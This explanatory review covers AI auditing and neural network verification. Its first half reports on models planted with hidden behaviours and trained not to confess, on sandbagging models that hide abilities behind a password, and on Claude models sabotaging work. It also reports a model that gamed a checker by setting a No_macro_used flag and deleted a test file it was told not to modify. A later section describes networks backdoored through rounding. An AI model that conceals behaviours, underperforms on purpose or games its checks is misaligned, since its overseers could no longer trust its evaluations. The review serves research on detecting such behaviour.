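AuditBench allows a larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess. The stronger of their two methods for this, which also penalised confessions directly, cut the confession rate from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents and from 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations, according to their summary of the work.

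An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone.

The best tools read only outputs. One of them makes the model continue raw text with no conversation format, while a second model supplies a varied set of prompts. This raised the success rate to 58.0%, and two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The five white-box tools, which read or alter activations, had mixed effects:

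| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change in success from adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

In the last group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A tool can make the agent do worse by distracting it. For example, steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. Its success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

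White-box tools helped the agent find some behaviours that it missed with plain chat. Among the models trained on documents and less strongly against confession, one was quietly hostile to AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle, but in 15 with each of two output-only tools. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find another behaviour, giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The SAE and the oracle read activations from 50 general prompts, which may have contained nothing to set off the favouritism. The agent found this behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs with an output-only tool that had the model write the user's messages, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

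Sometimes the tools turned up evidence that the agent didn't understand. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The SAE showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might find more with the same tools.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these results don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier than in a real audit, where somebody has to decide which suspicions to act on.

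### Models that hide their abilities

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide what safeguards a model needs. A model that conceals its abilities, which researchers call *sandbagging*, could end up with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. A blue team had to identify those two.

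The red team made the sandbaggers hard to identify. One sandbagger, Cedar, had 70 billion weights but imitated an 8-billion-weight model so well that the blue team found nothing suspicious in its answers. The other, Oak, held back only on hacking tasks, and its "password" was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the list of tools. Two of the harmless models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the red team expected to set off probes.

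The blue team first spent up to 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and applying deception probes. It then got another 80 person-hours, when it could also train the models. To win, it had to estimate at least a 90% chance of sandbagging for each sandbagger and at most a 50% chance for each harmless model.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate before training access | After training access |
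|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless 8-billion-weight model with idle layers added | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team judged one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. In the second phase, it judged two models correctly and still wrongly flagged two of the harmless ones.

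Taylor and colleagues think that relying more on the probes would have helped somewhat. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests even though its answers looked innocent. But they also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and to Maple because of a poorly chosen baseline. They couldn't detect Oak's sandbagging. The blue team didn't know which of these signals to trust and relied mostly on the outputs. Nobody played the game with probes alone, so there is no success rate for the probes by themselves.

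The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. Features related to errors, hedging and refusal tended to be more prominent in the two sandbaggers than in the original Llama. But the original's most active feature on the tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

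The most useful method was to train a model on one correct solution to a test problem and see whether its score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply. The blue team ran out of time with Oak, but the researchers later found that the method would have raised its score on the hacking tasks by about 35 percentage points. Baobab, a harmless model, also improved by 10 points on a science test, so the team remained suspicious of it. This kind of false alarm matters much less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because the training brings out the ability whether the model was hiding it or merely not using it. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with a trained-in password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without being trained to.

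### How much access auditors need

These games are relevant to how much access developers should give auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that giving auditors more than black-box access carries more risks, and does not settle when they need it. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit does require more, including permission to train the model. In the UK game, being able to train the model helped auditors more than being able to read its activations. A developer can allow this without handing over the weights by running the training on its own computers.

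Even an audit that only examines a model's outputs may need more access than the public gets. AuditBench's best tools made the model continue raw text, write the user's side of a conversation, or begin its answer with words the auditor had chosen, none of which is possible in an ordinary chat window.

### Internals in release decisions

Anthropic has also tested its release audit in a blind game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher working with an auditing agent correctly identified all five within two hours, from behaviour alone. The agent by itself exposed only one saboteur. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence got lost in the averages and summaries of thousands of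 conversations. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide, so the game doesn't show whether the audit would catch a model that conceals its intentions.

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic examines models' internals to look for that kind of concealment. For the April card on Claude Mythos Preview, it tried to weaken an early version's awareness of being tested by subtracting related directions from its activations. As a control, it did the same with random directions. Subtracting the related directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly help with misuse, but the level stayed below that of two earlier Claude models without steering. Deception hardly changed. These results give at least a rough idea of how much better the model behaved in ordinary tests because it was aware of being tested.

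The April card also describes a task in which Mythos Preview used macros despite being required not to. It then added a line to its script that set an otherwise unused variable called No_macro_used to True. The activation verbalizer described this as a trick to fool a checker, although the model's written reasoning didn't mention one. In another task, the model deleted a test file it was not supposed to modify. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to grading on about 10% of the tokens, while the SAE showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for grading. Anthropic trusts the verbalizer here and suspects that its SAEs are too small. That seems plausible, but Anthropic did not test whether the apparent thoughts about grading affected the model's behavior.

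In both tasks, someone reading the transcript could have seen the macros and the deleted file, but examining the model's internals added a probable motive. Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* lists features linked to concealment alongside visible incidents, such as an escape from a restricted environment. In its June card, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions, and that its internals indicated it was aware that these actions were transgressive.

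By September, Anthropic was placing its white-box analyses in a system card chapter on how reliable the alignment assessment is. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence from behaviour.

### The best check, or one layer among several?

The case for looking inside a model is strongest when the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. To behave differently in real use, it has to compute something that separates the two situations, and an auditor might be able to find that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point about prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Developers can now discover such a prompt only by trying it, and he hopes that looking inside models would let them block all such prompts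 systematically.

Some experimental evidence suggests that audits that look inside a model can find what tests miss. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when models with a planted backdoor were about to misbehave, even though the models had seemed safe in training. The probes' high scores for Cedar also suggest this.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, does not expect current approaches, with or without interpretability, to produce highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he still considers interpretability worthwhile as one part of a portfolio that also includes staged temptations and training a model to be more forthcoming. He objects that people who want studying a model's internals to be the only right approach often demand a rigour from black-box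 methods that interpretability can't provide either.

Nanda's own team has since given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now prefers methods it can check on concrete tasks, as Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had come to favor probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

Evidence from a model's internals also has to convince people. A commenter on *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* doubts that anyone could persuade others that a model is deceptive without evidence from its behaviour. The UK blue team didn't believe its own probe's result about Cedar, even though the result was correct.

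So far, the games mostly support Nanda's view. White-box tools added little on average in AuditBench, and in the UK game the probes both helped and misled the auditors. However, most of AuditBench's behaviours show up in the outputs once an auditor asks the right question, so they don't properly test the case that worries the other side. Cedar comes closest to that case, but it is only one model. The rules also barred the red team from training it against white-box detectors, although earlier research had shown that such training can work.

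### When an audit finds nothing

Imagine an auditor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. Let d be the chance that the audit finds such an aim if there is one, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm on a clean model. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim becomes

0.1(1 − d) / [0.1(1 − d) + 0.9(1 − f)]

With no false alarms, a detection rate of 99% would lower the 10% to 0.1%. A rate of 58%, like that of AuditBench's best tool, would lower it only to 4.5%, and a rate of 22% only to 8%. If the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f, the audit leaves the 10% unchanged. An audit can even shift the estimate in the wrong direction. In the first phase of the UK game, the only model that the blue team cleared was a sandbagger.

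It takes many games to measure the detection rate d. An audit that catches only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Repeating an audit may not help much either, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. Five runs would all fail only 11% of the time if each had an independent 35.5% chance of success, but AuditBench's average combines behaviours with very different success rates. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. More runs with the same tools would mostly find the same behaviours again.

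A rate measured on planted behaviours may also be wrong for natural ones. On AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and the groups differed only in how the researchers had trained them. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which group is most like future frontier models. An auditor who finds nothing in a new model therefore doesn't know what value of d to use in the formula.

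## What can be proved about a network from its weights?

Unlike an audit, a proof rules out missed failures among the inputs it covers, but someone must first state exactly what to prove.

A *verifier* is a program that takes a network's file and a *query*, which consists of a set of inputs and a condition that the output should meet for every input in the set. The verifier can prove the condition, refute it with a *counterexample* (an input from the set that breaks it), or leave the query undecided, usually because time has run out. Anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the counterexample, but a proof is a long calculation on the weights, so its users mostly have to trust the verifier.

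### Three upper bounds for a small network

The small network introduced at the start computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). If both inputs range from −1 to 1, how large can y get?

Interval arithmetic gives a quick upper bound on y. Each hidden unit's sum lies between −2 and 2, so after ReLU each unit lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is too high, because the upper unit reaches 2 only when x2 is 1, and the lower unit reaches 2 only when x2 is −1. Interval arithmetic computes each unit's range separately, without accounting for the fact that both units depend on the same x2.

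Linear relaxation keeps track of that. When u is between −2 and 2, ReLU(u) never rises above the straight line u/2 + 1, which meets it at both ends. Replacing each ReLU by this line gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2

The x2 terms cancel, and x1 is at most 1, so y is at most 3.

The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. A verifier can remove it by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU is *active* when it passes its sum on unchanged and *inactive* when it gives 0. In each case the network is an ordinary linear formula:

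| Upper unit | Lower unit | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2·x1 | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2. Intervals are enough to prove that y stays below 4.5, and lines are enough to prove that it stays below 3.5, but proving that it stays below 2.5 requires splitting. The claim that y stays below 1.5 is false, as the counterexample x1 = 1, x2 = 0 shows.

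### Why bounds loosen with depth

In a deep network, each layer starts from the overestimates of the layer before. Suppose every layer turns its two inputs a and b into a + b and a − b, with added constants that keep every ReLU active. Two such layers produce 2a and 2b (plus constants), so the true ranges double every two layers. Interval arithmetic doubles the ranges at every layer, so after two layers its intervals are four times as wide as at the start, which is twice the true width. After 20 layers, they are 1,024 times too wide.

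Lines are exact in this example because the verifier can write each unit as a formula in the original inputs and let terms cancel. Accuracy is lost only at *unstable* units, which are active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. For a sum between −2 and 2, the line is up to 1 too high, and for a sum between −4 and 4, the line is u/2 + 2, which is up to 2 too high. A loose range in one layer therefore makes the line in the next layer less accurate.

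The shape of the input set also matters. A query about an image may limit the change to each pixel separately, which gives a box of allowed images, or limit the overall distance from the original, which gives a ball. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, point out that the corners of a box drawn around a ball in n dimensions are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, √n is about 55. Their method instead tracks how the weights stretch and tilt the ball. On five image networks, it increased the share of images with a proof by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

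Tighter bounds usually take more computing. According to Chiu and colleagues, verifiers based on semidefinite programming give some of the tightest known bounds for balls of inputs but become impractical for networks with more than about 10,000 units, while linear bounds scale to millions.

### The worst case

Splitting removes the error the lines introduce, but each unstable unit can double the number of cases. Thirty unstable units can produce about a billion cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

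There is probably no general way around this growth, because a fast verifier could also solve logic puzzles that nobody knows how to solve fast. A puzzle of this kind asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a long list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Write true as 1 and false as 0. The hidden unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

then gives 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Let the network's first output be 1 minus the sum of one such unit for each clause, so that it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The inputs could also be fractions, so a second output adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the variables. This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second output 0.

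Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test queries built in much the same way, with one hidden layer and up to 100 variables. The construction shows that finding a counterexample is at least as hard as any problem in the class NP. The problem is also in NP, because once the active units are specified, the network becomes linear, and standard methods can quickly check whether a counterexample with that pattern exists. It is therefore *NP-complete*. This describes the worst case, and the problem is much easier for many real networks.

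### The aircraft collision networks

An experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, consists of 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 hidden units and about 13,000 weights. Its five inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and its five outputs score possible turns. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used these networks to test a verifier called Reluplex. One of the ten properties they checked requires that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching.

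Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In the 2026 competition, which allowed 116 seconds per query, three tools solved all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. The winning tool often needed only about two seconds.

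### How current tools work

Part of this progress comes from better hardware, but the methods have also changed. Most modern verifiers use *branch and bound*, which calculates bounds first and splits the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

Suppose the verifier has to check whether y stays below 2.5 in the small network. The lines give an upper bound of 3, so the verifier splits on the upper unit. If that unit is inactive, the line for the lower unit gives a maximum of 2, and this branch needs no more work. If the upper unit is active, the bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the lower unit and gets at most 2 in both cases. It therefore checks three cases instead of four. In a large network, a good bound can close a branch that would otherwise have split into millions of cases.

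*Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that this suits graphics processors because the cases don't depend on each other, so the processor can calculate the bounds for many of them at once. For networks with few inputs, the verifier can split the range of an input, for example into x1 below 0 and x1 above 0, instead of splitting on a hidden unit.

Choosing better lines can tighten these bounds. Any line α·u with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for a ReLU whose sum u can have either sign. Suppose we want to prove that y in the small network is never below x1. With α = 0 for both units, the lower bound on y − x1 is −x1, which can be as low as −1, so it doesn't prove the property. With α = 1/2 for both, the two lines add up to x1, so y − x1 is at least 0 and the property is proved. A method called α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for good slopes.

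When a split treats a unit as inactive, it restricts the inputs to those that make the unit's sum negative, but ordinary bound propagation ignores this restriction. β-CROWN, a later method, adds a penalty for inputs that violate the restriction and adjusts the size of the penalty along with the slopes. Some tools also record combinations of choices found to be impossible, so they can skip every other branch that contains one.

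Many verifiers also use gradient-based attacks to look for counterexamples, often before attempting a proof. These attacks run the network, although the proof itself uses only calculation.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

A developer can train a network to be easier to verify. In *certified training*, the training program calculates bounds on the network's outputs that hold for each picture under every allowed change. It then adjusts the weights so that the right label still scores highest in the worst case those bounds allow. Networks trained this way tend to have tighter bounds.

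Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained in this way. An independent change to each pixel of up to 2/255 means two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. "Proved" in the table means that the network labels the picture correctly and that no allowed change alters the label. These are four of the six:

| Pictures and allowed change | Network | Correct | Proved | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
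|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training a network to resist small changes to its input greatly lowers its accuracy. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the network trained to resist changes of 8/255, which are still barely visible, classifies 57% correctly.

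The wide network labels more pictures correctly than the standard one but has been proved stable on fewer. If every undecided case turned out to be stable, the wide network would be stable on 74.6% of pictures and the standard one on 72.6%, so the wide network may be more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries ended without an answer, after about 35 days of computing in total.

In principle, certified training need not reduce accuracy. Albarghouthi describes a theorem that every network has a counterpart that computes nearly the same function and for which interval arithmetic gives nearly exact bounds. But the known construction is probably exponentially large, so it has little practical use.

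Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. A program called Relusplitter does this by making stable units unstable. In the 2026 competition, the two best tools solved all 120 queries in a set based on this program, but another good tool solved only 78% of them. A failure to prove a property may therefore be due more to how the weights are arranged than to what the network does.

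### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 queries, and an extended track had six more benchmarks with 245 queries.

The organisers ran every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Most teams chose one with a single graphics processor. Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which normally could total no more than six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150.

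α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won both tracks. It solved 3,164 queries in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, or 92%. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 79% and 78%. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it gave no wrong answers.

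The winner solved every query in 13 of the 24 benchmarks. The results on some of the others were much less complete:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Time limit per query | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% | 88.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 88.5% | 89.0% |
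| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 480 seconds | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 61.5% | 55.5% |

Easy queries raise the overall share to 94%. The safeNLP benchmark supplied 1,080 of the 3,373 queries, all about two tiny networks, and without it the winner's share drops to 91%. The winning team also helped propose seven of the benchmarks. This isn't necessarily unfair, since the team made several of them harder by removing queries that simple bounds could already prove. But the benchmarks aren't a random sample of what users might want to verify.

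The number of weights poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, yet both tools solved a much smaller share of the queries about them. Some of the VGG-16 queries allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units stable. For the traffic sign networks, whose weights and activations are mostly limited to +1 and −1, every solved query was a refutation rather than a proof.

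One entrant, SuperSimple, solved 46% of the main track without splitting, by trying an attack and then calculating linear bounds. On ACAS Xu it proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so most of the proofs there needed more than a single pass of bounds.

### Wrong answers

Verifiers can have bugs, so some of the competition's benchmarks test the verifiers themselves. The logic puzzles have known answers: 50 have a solution and 50 don't. Four tools got all 100 right, while SuperSimple got 14 wrong.

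SoundnessBench contains queries with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. A tool that misses a counterexample makes no error if it leaves the query undecided, but an unsound tool may wrongly declare the property proved.

These are the tools that lost points for wrong answers in the main track:

| Tool | Answers penalised |
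|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The counts mix false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous than false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. SobolBox, however, only samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, so its claims to have verified a property are not sound, as its developer acknowledges. The competition still awarded points for those claims when nobody produced a counterexample.

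That rule also makes one of the best results hard to trust. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT did much worse than the leaders on CIFAR-100, and all of its penalties came from ACAS Xu and another benchmark. The transformer benchmark excludes queries for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so the competition probably wouldn't have caught false proofs, though all 200 may be correct.

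Ladner and colleagues want stricter tests of soundness. In the longer term, they want each tool to output its proof in a form that another program can check, so that users would need to trust only the checker.

### Compared with 2025

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller contest, with seven tools in the final results and 16 benchmarks in the main track. α,β-CROWN won that one too, solving 2,575 queries, and NeuralSAT came second with 2,437. The 2026 track had eight more benchmarks, so the increase to 3,164 does not measure progress. The organisers of both contests said they would like some benchmarks designed for comparing years.

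A better sign of progress is that seven benchmarks moved from the extended track to the main one, including VGG-16 and the vision transformers. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half the participants vote for it, so more teams now seem willing to compete on such networks. But the largest network is still VGG-16, which has been a benchmark since 2022.

The 2025 contest also revealed a problem with counterexamples that only just break a rule. Because of rounding, the same input could break the rule on one computer and satisfy it on another. Under strict scoring, the organisers counted 55 wrong answers from SobolBox and seven from all the other tools together. Accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth raised those counts to 437 and 58. For 2026, the organisers decided that a near miss in the output could earn points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

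### What kinds of property can tools handle?

Many queries concern *local robustness*, meaning that a label stays the same under small changes to one particular input. Verifiers can cover much larger regions when a network has few inputs. One benchmark contains networks with two to six inputs, built for control tasks, and each query is whether a safety condition holds for every state within stated limits. If the condition is proved, a system that starts in a safe region stays there, as long as the network's built-in model of the system is right. The winning tool settled all 12 queries, proving six and refuting six.

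Other benchmarks test whether a database network's prediction error stays within a limit, whether a drone's controller is stable, and whether predicted power flows respect the limits of an electricity grid. The safeNLP queries concern questions such as "Are you a robot?" and requests for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier sorts the lists. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer for every list in a box that contains many rewordings of one sentence. Tools proved 418 of these properties and refuted 662, but the proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that produces its inputs.

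*Relational* properties compare several runs, possibly of different networks. For example, we might want a network's output never to fall when one input rises (monotonicity). Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, tested their tool on 817 relational problems, including ones about ACAS Xu and traffic signs. The competition's new query format, which most tools could read in 2026, allows such comparisons. Four tools refuted all 50 monotonicity queries in a new set about ACAS Xu networks.

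### Language models

Verifiers can't yet prove useful properties of a whole language model, partly because of its size and partly because of attention, the transformer's operation for combining tokens. An ordinary layer multiplies each activation by a fixed weight. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) points out that attention multiplies and divides activations by one another, and these all vary with the input. If a lies between −1 and 1, for example, a·a lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as independent and returns the wider range from −1 to 1.

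Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verifiers to single layers instead, mainly in GPT-2. They wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of labelled features, stay accurate when someone rewords the text. For each layer, they built a set of activations around those the reworded sentences produced. They then used the verifier to compute a limit on the difference between the true activations and the autoencoder's output.

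In a typical case for an early layer, the verifier proved that no activation was off by more than 1. The limits were much looser in later layers, but attacks also found larger errors there, so the verifier was not the only cause. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier in the loop reduced its proven error by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of its 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest after rewording. Ladner and Althoff suspect that GPT-2 is partly responsible, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21% of the time.

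To extend this to the whole model, they propose proving something about each block of layers separately and linking the results. This works only if every possible output of one block lies inside the set of inputs assumed for the next. So far, that condition hasn't been met. For the sixth layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has about 124 million weights, the assumed set was about five times too small.

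## What does such a proof leave uncovered?

A proof about a network covers one written property on one set of inputs, and normally assumes exact arithmetic. Any other claim about the finished product needs other evidence.

### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier can check that "the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 0.01" because this statement translates directly into inequalities. Nobody has found such a translation for "the model does not deceive the user". Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on the facts and on what the reader will conclude from it, and a network's inputs and outputs contain neither.

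The usual workaround is to replace the property with a program that checks the output. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) count a language model's answer as toxic if the public classifier Detoxify gives it a score of at least 0.5, and as a privacy leak if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the energy company Enron's archive. Both rules are precise, but a proof based on the first inherits Detoxify's mistakes, and the second misses an answer that reveals only somebody's home address. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the chosen checker, and note that ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness.

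### Inputs outside the set

Suppose someone proves that a classifier's label stays the same around each of 10,000 images of handwritten digits when each of the 784 pixels may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The allowed changes form a box around each image that contains at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, of all possible images, so the proofs together cover at most 10⁻⁵⁴⁴ of them. Most of the uncovered images are meaningless noise, but a digit in a new person's handwriting would almost certainly be uncovered too. If new images come from the same source as the test images, the share of test images with a proof is still a useful estimate of the share of new images that could be given one, though it has a margin of error like any test result.

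For a language model, the natural input set is every prompt up to some length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query the model might have to try them all. They propose approximating the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine with finitely many states that existing methods can analyse. So far, their conversion handles one-layer transformers.

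### Rounding

Computers round the results of their calculations. The common 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not the number between them, so adding 1 to the first has no effect. From left to right,

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0

16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

The order of additions therefore matters, and it depends on the chip and the software.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to proofs about two small image classifiers. They darkened an image until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just prove its label stable. Then they found the allowed change that brought the network closest to a different label, and added tiny random changes to it, looking for one where rounding errors changed the label. They tried this on 32 images from each of two collections,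 with five ways of running each network. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 with handwritten digits and 66 with CIFAR-10 pictures.

These were deliberately chosen borderline cases. CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, proved stability for 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false proofs for them. Jia and Rinard could also get a false proof from CROWN, but only with a network they designed themselves.

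Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a malicious designer can make a network's answers depend on how its arithmetic is carried out. They gave a digit classifier an extra unit that computes a sum like the ones above, and made the classifier answer wrongly when the result revealed a particular precision or order of operations. One version got 98.11% of digits right when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time, and 0.11% when the same processor handled them one at a time.

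The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations detected that version, but six missed a harder one. All ten missed the version triggered by precision and another triggered only by a very unusual order of additions. However, the unwanted behavior in this last version never appeared in any environment the researchers tried.

An honest developer's network is unlikely to contain such a switch, and a proof with a comfortable margin would probably survive ordinary rounding. Jia and Rinard warn, however, that a margin guarantees nothing unless somebody has bounded the rounding error. A proof about exact arithmetic gives much less protection when the network comes from a stranger. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and order of operations on the deployed machine and making the verifier follow them exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights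 and activations to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the grid removes the errors. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes attempts to write the network as a C program and verify that program.

### The system around the network

A proof can show that a collision avoidance network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead. But the network's inputs come from sensors, and if a sensor reports the other aircraft in the wrong place, the network can give dangerous advice without violating the proven property. The proof also doesn't cover whether the pilot follows the advice.

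A language model usually runs inside a larger system that includes the developer's instructions, filters, and software that picks each token from the model's probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues' bounds hold for one standard way of picking tokens, and a product that uses another setting needs new bounds. A model that can search the web also reads text written by strangers, so nobody can list its inputs in advance.

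### Recent proofs about transformers

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) verified whole transformers, though small ones. The ten models had up to six layers and included two versions of TinyBERT, a compact public language model. They classify reviews as positive or negative. The property verified is that this label stays the same when the vector for one word moves by at most a stated distance. Such a proof covers a synonym only if its vector lies within that distance.

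Their method tightens the bounds on the products inside attention. If two activations q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two valid upper bounds on their product are

qk ≤ 1 + q − k

qk ≤ 1 − q + k

When q is 1 and k is −1, the first bound gives 3 and the second gives the exact product, −1. When q is −1 and k is 1, the first bound is exact and the second gives 3. Earlier work always used the same bound. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid bound, so Liu and colleagues search for the best weights. On six-layer models, their method proved stability for distances up to 3.6 times as large as before. It took an average of 11 to 16 minutes per problem, compared with about ten seconds for the earlier method.

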